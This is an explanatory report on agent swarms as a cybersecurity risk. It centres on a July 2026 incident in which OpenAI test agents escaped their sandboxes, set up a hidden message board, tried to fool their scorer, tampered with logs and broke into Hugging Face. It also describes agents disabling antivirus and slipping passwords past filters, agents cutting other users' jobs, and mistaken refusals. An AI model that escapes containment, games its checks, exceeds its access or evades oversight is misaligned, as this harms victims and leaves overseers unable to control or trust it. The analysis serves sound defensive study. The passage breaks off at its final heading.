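# Swarms of autonomous AI agents as a cybersecurity risk, and how regulators might respond

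## What an agent swarm is and how it differs from older automated attacks

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs it and sets its task. A swarm is a large number of agents running at the same time whose actions affect one another, whether or not anyone designed them to cooperate.

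Companies now run agents by the hundred or the thousand, mostly for ordinary work such as writing software. The security worry is that a program able to read, plan and act can also break into computers, and that a large group of such programs may do harm that no test of a single one would reveal. (Swarms that spread propaganda are a different problem, because they work on people's opinions rather than on computer systems.)

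### How one agent works

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, which only produces text. A fairly simple program around the model turns that text into action. The computer scientist Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, describes this program as a loop. It sends the model a prompt containing the goal, a record of what has happened so far, and a request for the next action. It then carries out whatever action the model outputs, adds the result to the record, and prompts the model again.

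Suppose an agent has to find out why a website is down. It reads the error log and finds that the errors began just after a software update, so it calls a tool that lists recent changes to the code. It then picks out a suspicious change and opens it. Nobody scripted these steps, and a different log would have led to different ones.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A human or automated monitor can read this text, called the chain of thought. It is useful evidence, but it doesn't record the model's actual computation. Newport points to studies in which models produced plausible reasoning that had little to do with how they reached the answer.

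*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung et al., 2026) gives the standard list of an agent's parts: a model that reasons and plans, a way to take in information, tools, and a memory. The tools make the biggest difference to security, because a filter can catch a harmful sentence before anyone reads it but cannot reverse an email or bank transfer the agent has already sent.

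The damage an agent can do therefore depends heavily on its access. To use a company's systems, it needs a credential, meaning a password, key or token that the systems accept as proof of identity or permission. Operators can try to limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep what runs inside it from affecting anything outside.

### How agents come to act together

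The most common arrangement is a coordinator with workers. An agent that runs for a long time accumulates a long record, which clutters its prompt and confuses the model. So the coordinator gives a single step to a new agent, which starts with a clean prompt, does the step and sends back the result. Workers can start their own workers. This is a form of delegation, in which a person or agent gives another agent a task and the authority to act. Newport finds the word "swarm" overblown for this arrangement and prefers to call it a way of managing prompts.

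Agents can also share a message space where any of them can post or reply. *The Future of Agentic Security* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes a composite example. At 2 a.m. an alert activates an on-call agent, which opens a channel in the company's chat system and traces the fault to a recent code change. It then asks a coding agent, in plain English, to write a fix, and asks a search agent who is responsible for the code. The other agents reply in the channel.

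According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), current agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, making a clear request and getting back a clear result. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals and no hierarchy.

In the loosest arrangement, the agents share only the systems they use. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) describes four simulations in which several users each had their own agent, and the agents had to share something, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. In all four, the group did worse than when one agent served everybody, even though no attacker was involved. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

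One of these arrangements can turn into another, so an operator who sets up separate agents cannot assume that they will stay separate. Newport first described the agents behind the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as coordinators with workers, but then corrected that account. According to the correction, they appear to have been many hundreds of separate loops that ran on the same servers and had begun leaving each other messages.

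A mathematics project shows how large agent swarms can now be. In September 2026 the AI company OpenAI set agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the group that solved it had roughly 10,000 agents running at once, and that the solution came about 88 hours after the first agents started. Agents could message others in their own group. OpenAI's staff encouraged groups to try different approaches, then used another AI tool to collect the most useful insights from each group and fed them back as new prompts.

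The work on this one problem took 2.7 million messages, or about 500 a minute. A person reading one every ten seconds, eight hours a day, every day, would need about two and a half years to read them all.

### What a swarm adds to a botnet

Attackers have commanded large numbers of machines for decades. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers that follow fixed commands. Its best-known use is the denial-of-service attack, in which thousands of machines send requests to one website until it can no longer answer real visitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats such attacks as a preview of what swarms could do. Each machine is weak, but together they send more traffic than the defender assumes one source can send.

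Like a botnet, a hostile swarm would be large and distributed. Blocking one member would achieve little, and there may be no single point where defenders could stop the whole swarm.

Swarms differ from botnets in what each member can do by itself. When a machine in a botnet meets a new defence, it keeps repeating its command until a person writes a better one. Static strategies and the pace of human coordination therefore limit the whole network, as Hammond and colleagues note. An agent in the same position reads the error message, works out what went wrong and tries something else. It can also plan several steps ahead and, if it shares a message space with other agents, tell them what worked so that they need not repeat its mistakes.

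Machines that follow one command behave alike, so a defender who recognises the pattern on one computer can look for it on all the others. This familiar defence is weaker against a swarm, because agents with the same goal may each take a different route.

It is less clear how much the cooperation itself adds. Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, discusses an Anthropic experiment that compared a coordinated swarm with agents that each searched a separate section of code for security flaws. The two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same amount of generated text. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson argues that coordination would help more in real intrusions, because many agents can do more before defenders respond and one agent's discovery can prompt another to look for the same weakness elsewhere. That seems plausible,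 but the argument doesn't rest on a measurement. For now, it is safer to say that a swarm is faster than a single agent and spreads what it finds than to say that it achieves more with the same amount of generated text.

Agent swarms also differ from botnets in cost. A botnet's owner uses other people's computers and electricity, but somebody has to pay for every word an agent generates. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, the software developer Willison (2026) calculated that all the text OpenAI's agents produced in the Navier–Stokes effort, including their attempts at other problems, would cost about $15 million at the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model. Few criminals have that much to spend, but an attack on a badly defended company would need far fewer agents.

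### Three sources of harm

Unlike a botnet, which by definition has a criminal behind it, a swarm of agents may do damage without one, and the right remedy depends on where the harm began.

The simplest case is a malicious operator who gives the agents a harmful task. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group it calls GTG-1002 had used its model, Claude, in an espionage campaign. Developers train their models to refuse harmful tasks, so an agent has to judge whether a task is legitimate. It can make a false alarm, which means treating a legitimate task or action as harmful, or a miss, which means treating a harmful one as legitimate. Monitors that watch agents make the same two errors.

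An outsider can also hijack an honest operator's agents, usually through prompt injection. The outsider places text in material an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Botnets don't have this weakness in quite the same form, because their machines don't interpret ordinary text as instructions. In the 2 a.m. example, the Coalition for Secure AI says the danger begins when the on-call agent opens the logs, since logs can contain text that strangers wrote. An instruction planted there can be worded in endless ways, and the coalition's paper reports that experts currently consider it theoretically impossible to prove that a model will never obey one.

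Agents can also cause harm nobody asked for. They can make mistakes, such as sending an email to the wrong recipient, or engage in reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designers did not intend. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them.

Li and colleagues make similar distinctions in their review of 40 safety benchmarks, which treats direct misuse, prompt injection, faulty use of tools and misdirected goals as separate categories. They found that most benchmarks test outside pressure, such as harmful requests and planted instructions. Far fewer test harm that starts with the agent itself, so researchers have measured the third source least.

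Agents may take a victim's files because their operator is malicious, because an attacker has hijacked them through prompt injection, or because they misread an honest operator's task. These cases can look identical to the victim, but they call for different remedies. The threat of prison may deter a malicious operator, but it doesn't stop agents from misreading a task. Making agents more resistant to prompt injection doesn't help when the operator wrote the harmful instruction. The causes can also combine, since one hijacked agent may pass its instructions on to others that nobody attacked directly.

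### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Hammond and colleagues, and Schroeder de Witt in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), both claim that a swarm can be insecure even when each of its agents is secure, because some threats arise from the interaction between agents.

In a simple example, a company runs two agents. Agent A reads the company's logs and reports faults, but cannot change anything. Agent B edits the company's software, but takes requests only from inside the company and never reads material from outside. Both follow least privilege, the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs.

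A reviewer assesses each agent separately and approves both, reasoning that a stranger who hijacks A through the logs could at worst cause a misleading report, and that no stranger can reach B. Then someone adds the agents to the same chat channel so that A can ask B for help. Neither agent's permissions have changed, but a stranger's text can now influence A, A can send a request to B, and B can change the software.

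The Coalition for Secure AI uses nearly the same pair and identifies an old flaw in access control, the "confused deputy", in which a program with more privileges acts on behalf of one with fewer. Let P(A) be the set of things A may do and P(B) the set of things B may do. If B does whatever A asks, A can effectively do everything in either set, P(A) ∪ P(B). The company's unwritten rule was that nothing that reads strangers' text may change the software. Each set follows this rule, but their union breaks it. Nobody had counted A's ability to make requests of B as a permission.

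The problem is easy to fix between two agents. In the Coalition's example, the coding agent may only propose a change, not make it. But this kind of safeguard controls what passes between agents, so someone must first notice that they are connected. Among *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs. Two agents make one pair, 100 make 4,950, and 10,000 make almost 50 million, not counting chains of three or more.

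A group of agents needs to be checked as a group, but securing each agent still helps. The attack would fail more often if A were harder to hijack or B were more suspicious of odd requests. Hammond and colleagues also note that designers might make a system of many agents more robust than a single agent, because some agents can carry on when others fail.

When Hammond and colleagues published in February 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare, and much of the case rested on small experiments and comparisons with other networks. Later academic work such as *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) repeats the conclusion and cites both papers for it, which shows agreement but adds little new evidence. The incidents of the past year are stronger evidence, and Anderson argues that they include several of the threats the two papers described.

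Developers have been slow to test how agents behave in groups. Hammond and colleagues knew of no security tests of leading models that covered more than one system at a time. Eighteen months later, Anderson looked through system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, and found only two kinds of test involving several agents: some basic ones in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5, and a business simulation called Vending Bench Arena.

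## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems without being asked to. OpenAI had given each agent a hacking exercise in a sandbox and meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

This is the best-documented case of harm by an agent swarm, because three parties have published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the victim's side. OpenAI's technical report draws on the company's own logs. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the third account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt,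 2026). They examined the agents' chains of thought and the messages the agents sent one another.

### Tasks with no solution

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that measures hacking ability. Each task gives the agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Under the instructions, agents could use only the specified flaw, and any other method would count as a failure.

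OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have. It ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel, many of them for days.

Many of the tasks had no solution, because a flaw can be real but useless to an attacker, for example when the program discards the only output the flaw affects. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs are impossible to break in the intended way. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, have never been solved by any model. This figure may be lower because OpenAI's version of the test checked only whether the agent got the flag, not how, so agents may have "solved" some impossible tasks by other means.

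These tasks were a major cause of what followed. The unsolved 22 percent made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board. An agent with days to spend on an impossible task can't finish and stop, so it keeps looking for another way.

The choice of model made this worse. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

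### The first notes, in May

The sandboxes were supposed to have no open connection to the internet, but agents that write or test software often need to install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores packages, and let the agents fetch packages from it. Many agents used this copy with the same credential. Artifactory isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another, so it connected agents that OpenAI thought it had isolated.

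Agents began to use this connection two months before the attack, while OpenAI was still training the models. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. OpenAI points out that the credential they had been given already let them write to the store, so they did not have to break into anything.

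By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on notes other agents had written. On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package store. Their heavy use of it knocked it offline on 4 July.

OpenAI then replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased all the notes. It also blocked the route to administrator control and removed the shared credential from new work. Testing resumed on 7 July, before those leading the incident response understood what the notes meant.

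The old notes had been deleted before the agents started work in July, but their training had made them likely to write new ones. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate with other agents through an official messaging tool, and it believes that they carried this habit over to settings without the tool. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly level, but the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

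### The message board of 8 July

The agents found another way through Artifactory to the internet after about a day, shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July. By late afternoon they were leaving notes again. At about 23:00 an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the message board that most of the others would use. It had concluded that its task was impossible and noticed that other agents were using the same package store, so it posted a request for ideas.

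Other agents soon found the request and worked out how to reply. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board", one wrote in its chain of thought. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part, a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents made their most important discovery, which was how the test generated its flags. This gave them the correct answer to any task, and they could have submitted these answers for full marks.

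They did not, because they had read the ExploitGym research paper. They concluded from it that an automated scorer would check the full record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Much of the later activity, including the attack on Hugging Face, therefore resulted from the agents' mistaken belief that it did.

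The mistake changed what the agents were trying to do. An agent called itself "poisoned" if it had seen its flag, because it expected the automated scorer to detect this and disqualify it. Agents with impossible tasks now needed a way to make a false success look real, and any general method would help all of them. Some tried to swap their target programs for easier versions, and others looked for ways to interfere with the scorer. Some also tampered with the records of their own actions, mostly in small experiments aimed at the scorer.

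### How the agents divided the work

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent found it. The new agent had the same task as PHASEONE10841 but a much larger budget, so it could generate far more text before its run ended. PHASEONE10841 decided that the new agent could take over its research and sent it a file of findings. The new agent, which the investigators call PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name, began assigning work.

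The agent came to direct others without being appointed, because it had more time left than the agent it replaced, had a set of notes to start from, and tended to delegate. It sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents, which often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

Even so, PHASEONE[big] never controlled the group. It sent roughly 20 percent of all assignments on 9 July, but only about 5 percent by 11 July, when other agents had begun to coordinate the attack on Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents worked on problems it had not chosen.

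The agents also invented rules for sharing equipment and avoiding duplicate work. They named an "owner" for each piece of work, posted "HOLD" when others should wait, and allowed one another to veto plans. In one case, a file that several agents depended on disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore the file because the rules allowed only the owner to replace it. It announced a countdown and, after receiving no veto, restored the file, for which the owner later thanked it.

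But the rules often failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object before going ahead. Some ignored holds, and some overwrote each other's work. On 13 July an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Agents then began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check that they came from the same sender. At least 19 agents posted keys for this, and the board received 429 signed messages by the end of that day.

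Wijk and colleagues think cooperation let the group reach several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, however long it ran. The clearest example is observing the scorer. An agent's run ends once it submits its answer, so an agent working alone can never watch the scorer run and use what it learns. On the board, one agent could submit its answer and leave behind a program to report to the others what happened. One such experiment revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer.

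That is stronger evidence for the value of coordination than a theoretical comparison of swarms, but by 13 July the agents still had not found a general way to fool the scorer. They had also spent much effort on mistaken theories, such as a series of wrong predictions about when their sandboxes would restart. The investigators found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

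### Why some agents risked their own tasks

Some experiments could end the run of the agent that carried them out. On 9 July one agent urged another to try to force its own sandbox to restart, although this might crash it permanently. The second agent agreed, announced the test and sent no further messages. Within about ten minutes, other agents were posting warnings not to repeat it.

PHASEONE[big] made such experiments more systematic. It assigned some long-running agents to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer was allowed to shut down its own target program only if it accepted "permadeath", since it would almost certainly fail its task if the experiment did not work.

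Much of this looks less generous given the agents' false belief about the scorer. A "poisoned" agent expected to fail anyway, and an agent near the end of its budget had little time to succeed. Recruiters used this argument. One told a reluctant agent that it had no score left to lose and that its result would save hundreds of others. The agent wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining budget, but that fairness and the benefit to the group favoured going ahead.

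Self-interest doesn't explain everything, however, because agents regularly shared discoveries that did nothing for their own tasks. The investigators did not notice agents trying to benefit from the board while leaving the work to others, and many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers" or the "collective". Training is a plausible cause, since OpenAI had rewarded the research model for working well with other agents, but the investigators were not allowed to study how the behaviour arose.

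Agents would also make only limited sacrifices. The agent that first proposed leaving programs behind to watch the scorer prepared one itself, but deleted it minutes before submitting its answer because it had decided that the information was not worth the risk to its task.

Human intruders are usually cautious because they don't want to lose access that took effort to gain. A swarm can risk losing some of its agents to find out what is dangerous, as long as the others learn from those losses.

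### From an exposed password to 41 servers

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 noticed that the site held a restricted dataset of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. PHASEONE10841 then asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

The agents also needed a better route to the internet, and that same morning they gained the ability to run code in a sandbox that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. They later used the sandbox as a base for the attack. Modal's chief technology officer told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left open an access point that let anyone on the internet run code there, and that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform.

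At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials that somebody had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. OpenAI counts 14 credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. The agents made little progress for the rest of the day. They requested access to private datasets and tried to open accounts, but Hugging Face's systems rejected some of the agents as bots.

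Early on 11 July the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset. When one of Hugging Face's servers processed it, the server exposed private files, including credentials for the production systems that run the live service. The flaw let an attacker read files but not run programs. Another agent repeated the attack successfully and posted its method on the board.

That post led hundreds of agents to join an attack that grew out of one agent's discovery. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent, even though many wrote that the attack was outside their assigned task. At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 used a different kind of flaw to run its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It then became one of the main coordinators, assigning other agents to different "lanes" of the attack.

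Each system the agents entered contained credentials for others, including cloud services, private code, the company's internal messaging platform and its private network. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on a single server to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together) in less than 13 hours. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories and a large private file of CyberGym material.

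Hugging Face's records show the same burst of activity. The company recovered about 17,600 actions in all, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the number for each day:

| Date | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escaping the sandbox and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Exploring possible targets |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spreading through clusters and networks |
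| 12 July | 3,892 | Entering the internal network and code systems |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access and cleaning up |

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board suddenly stopped running, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Nobody has explained why they stopped. The investigators suspect an outside process ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together.

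The attack slowed but continued without these coordinators. The remaining agents collected more credentials later on 12 July and copied private source code early the next day. This suggests that defenders cannot rely on removing a swarm's leaders to stop it. However, the sudden loss of so many ordinary agents makes it hard to measure how much the coordinators mattered.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Three days later, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that the intruder had altered its public models or datasets. It correctly described the attacker as an autonomous system of agents, but did not know whose agents they were.

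OpenAI did not know either. Its own investigation turned up Hugging Face credentials, and when it asked Hugging Face to revoke them, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found key material that the earlier agents had left in the package store. They used it to regain administrator control of the store, then took control of a cluster in OpenAI's own research systems. Other agents can apparently use a swarm's tools after most of its members have stopped running.

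### What the agents wanted

The usual explanation is that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test from Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's technical account supported this. Adrien Carreira, who helped write that account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping what it could do. OpenAI agrees that the agents were looking for solutions, and calls the attack reward hacking.

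Wijk and colleagues argue instead that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. By the time of the attack, the agents already knew how to produce the flag for any task, and many were convinced that their own task had no legitimate solution. An answer key would have been of little use to those agents.

The investigators also had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. The model classified 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 as seeking credentials or shared equipment more generally. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping the group. When limited to one main motive per agent, the model labelled about 60 percent as seeking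 the scorer and about 30 percent as seeking solutions or earlier records.

These figures favour the investigators' explanation, but not decisively. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and the categories overlap. For instance, a record of an earlier attempt might contain a solution, but it might also show how the scorer had judged that attempt. Some agents had no clear plan and joined in hoping to find something useful. JAN183411, for example, wrote that old logs might contain new ideas even if every attempt in them had failed.

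Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, but not their reasoning. The agents' own writing suggests a broader aim than getting the test answers, though it isn't a perfect guide to what caused their behaviour. Someone who saw only the download of private test material would naturally conclude that the agents wanted the answers.

The disagreement affects which precautions would help. If the agents were only trying to get answers, keeping answer keys out of reach would remove most of the incentive. If they were trying to understand the scorer, securing the answer keys would not have helped much, and clearly explaining the scoring might have helped more. Removing the impossible tasks would make sense in either case.

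### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days working at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigators could not study how the behaviour had developed in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

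Between visits, the investigators' evidence grew from about 285 transcripts, the records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, to about 1,300. OpenAI had found that the first set contained only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, and it supplied many more. To test the larger set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the action that had produced each one. They found it for 93, so the basic numbers, such as how many agents used the board, are fairly reliable.

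The interpretation of those transcripts is less certain. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the material. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. It also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it did not point out that an agent's action was plainly malicious. The investigators found no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out.

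People could not have read everything in six days, so relying on them would have meant a much narrower investigation. A model from another company might still have been safer to use, since it would have been less likely to share the attackers' tendencies.

Critics have also objected that the report was not independent. OpenAI chose the scope, supplied the data and could remove any information that was not already public. It also limited how many passages of the agents' raw reasoning the report could quote. It gave the investigators free use of its models, which they estimated was worth about $400,000, and it can decide whether to invite them back after the next incident.

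Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. But they stand by their main claims. They took no payment for the work, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the report.

This is a reasonable defence of what the report contains, but it doesn't answer the complaint about scope, since a company can protect itself by limiting what investigators examine as well as by deleting what they find. The investigators did reach a different conclusion from OpenAI's about motive, and they described their methods frankly enough for readers to see the weak points. Their report is best read as an outside check carried out under terms set by OpenAI.

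### Similar incidents at other companies

OpenAI describes the intrusion as an outlier that required an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may well be rare, but its separate parts are not. For example, OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes since May, on tasks unrelated to hacking.

Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar incidents in their own tests. Wijk and colleagues write that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards. They cite an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour during cybersecurity testing.

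## How agents misjudge which tasks are legitimate, and what scale does to the errors

An agent has to judge whether a task is legitimate from the text it is given, and honest and dishonest people can write the same text. A request to find the weak points in a company's login page may come from the company's security team or from somebody planning a break-in. The agent usually can't check who is asking, so it relies on the wording, the setting and whatever reasons the operator gives.

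Training a model to be more suspicious reduces misses but increases false alarms, and training it to be more trusting does the opposite. To reduce both errors, the agent needs better judgement or better information.

### False alarms

Hugging Face's staff reportedly asked an AI model to help them analyse the attack logs from the July intrusion, and it mistakenly refused. Such logs are full of attack commands and stolen credentials, so a request to explain a break-in can look much like a request to help with one.

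Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble while investigating the attack at OpenAI's offices. Automated filters that look for signs of hacking interfered with their analysis until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters. OpenAI had switched the same filters off when it gave that model the hacking test in July, so they didn't hinder the attack. The investigators think the filters would probably have blocked many of the attack's steps had they been on.

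When a model refuses a legitimate task, the user mostly loses time, since they can try another model or do the work by hand. An agent that can block traffic, cancel credentials or shut down programs can do more damage. Suppose 5,000 agents each guard one of a company's computers, and a supplier sends out an urgent security update that resembles malware. If one agent blocks the update by mistake, one computer misses it, but if all 5,000 make the same mistake, every computer does. If the agents also cut off the supplier's account, the supplier can't send a corrected version.

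Agents with permission to strike back could respond to a false alarm by attacking an innocent company, whose own agents might then retaliate. This is hypothetical, but agents already interfere with legitimate work on a smaller scale. In one of the simulations by Paliskara and colleagues, agents for different researchers shared a computing budget. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other researchers' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Claude Opus 5 agents never did. The runs with this interference usually produced more valuable work overall, but that may not have helped the researchers whose jobs were stopped or cut back.

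### Misses in routine work

An agent can treat a harmful action as legitimate even when its job has nothing to do with security. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking ability of AI models, published *Emergent Cyber Behavior* in March 2026. The paper describes three experiments at a fictional firm, MegaCorp. Irregular built a real network of servers and applications, then added agents running on publicly available models. The agents researched documents, stored backups and drafted social media posts, and their standing instructions did not mention hacking.

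In the document experiment, a user asked for the name of the next chief executive, which was in a restricted file on the company's wiki. A lead agent gave the job to an analyst agent, which reported that it lacked access. But the lead agent had instructions not to take no for an answer and to have its workers find creative ways around obstacles. It invented an emergency, telling the analyst that the board was "FURIOUS" and ordering it to exploit any weakness it could find. The analyst found a flaw in the wiki software, posed as an administrator and fetched the file.

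The backup agent received a request to download a file that was in fact malware, and the server's antivirus program blocked the download. In one run, the agent came across an administrator's password, used it to turn off the antivirus program and finished the download.

In the third experiment, a user asked for a social media post that included an administrator's password, and claimed management had approved it. One agent wrote the post and another had to review it. The reviewer refused to publish, but the writer argued that such decisions were not theirs to make, and in some runs the reviewer gave in. A filter for leaked secrets then blocked the post. Sometimes the two agents worked together until they got the password past it.

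Irregular identifies four contributing causes:

- The agents could run almost any command.
- Their instructions stressed urgency and persistence.
- Messages such as "access denied" drew their attention to security barriers.
- Pairs of agents pushed each other to continue.

The social media experiment shows how the last of these works. The writer had instructions not to stop until the post was published, but the reviewer would not publish it, so the conversation could continue indefinitely unless one of them gave in.

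These experiments show that such misses can happen, but not how often, because Irregular gives no rates. It does report that the agents refused in most runs of the password experiment, and that the backup agent was likely to stop once the antivirus program intervened. Malicious users made the requests in both of those experiments, so only the wiki case shows agents turning an ordinary request into an attack.

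MegaCorp left an administrator's password in a script, so Irregular is being generous when it writes that the firm did everything right by conventional standards. The pushy instructions also matter, although Irregular considers them normal practice. Irregular also cites a real case from February 2026, in which a login barrier stopped a coding agent from shutting down a web server. The agent found another way to get full control of the machine instead of reporting the problem.

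### What 10,000 tasks do to a small error rate

Suppose an agent misjudges one task in 1,000, an error rate of 0.1 percent, and that an error on one task makes an error on another no more likely. If *p* is the error rate and *n* the number of tasks, the expected number of errors is *np*, and the chance of at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 10,000 tasks:

- expected errors: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
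- chance of at least one error: 1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%

The actual number will vary, but about 96 percent of the time it will be between 4 and 16.

A small test can easily miss an error rate of about 0.1 percent. Someone who tries the agent on 100 tasks has a 90 percent chance of seeing no errors. It takes about 3,000 tasks without an error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 0.1 percent.

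### When every copy makes the same mistake

The calculation above treats errors as independent, which is doubtful for a swarm of copies of one model because whatever fools one copy may fool the rest.

In the extreme case, 10,000 copies face the same situation, which has a 0.1 percent chance of triggering a flaw they all share. The expected number of errors is still 10 (0.001 × 10,000), but there is a 99.9 percent chance of no errors and a 0.1 percent chance of 10,000.

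Real swarms fall somewhere between these cases. Let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together. The standard deviation, which measures how far the number of errors typically strays from its average, is

√( *np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] )

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
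|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a test of a few agents, makes the swings ten times as large.

When agents make ten scattered errors a day, staff can find and fix them. If the errors instead come all at once, a company may first see nothing wrong for years and conclude that its agents are safe. Shared flaws also make a second review less useful. If two reviewers each miss 1 percent of harmful tasks and their errors are independent, only 0.01 percent of harmful tasks will get past both. If the reviewers are copies with the same blind spot, the full 1 percent will get past both.

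*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows the same pattern on a small scale. In its experiment on shared resources, each agent in a group of nine chose where to send a request, and the group could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups every agent saw the same number in its prompt, while in others each agent saw a different one. With OpenAI's Sol model, almost the same number of agents chose one particular option in both conditions (160 and 158 out of 216), but the groups with different numbers completed 7.25 jobs on average, compared with 5.12 for the groups with a common number. The problem was how the choices were distributed within each group, so counting individual choices would not have revealed it.

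The July intrusion involved a shared error too, since the agents drew their mistaken belief about the scorer from the same research paper.

### When harmful tasks are rare

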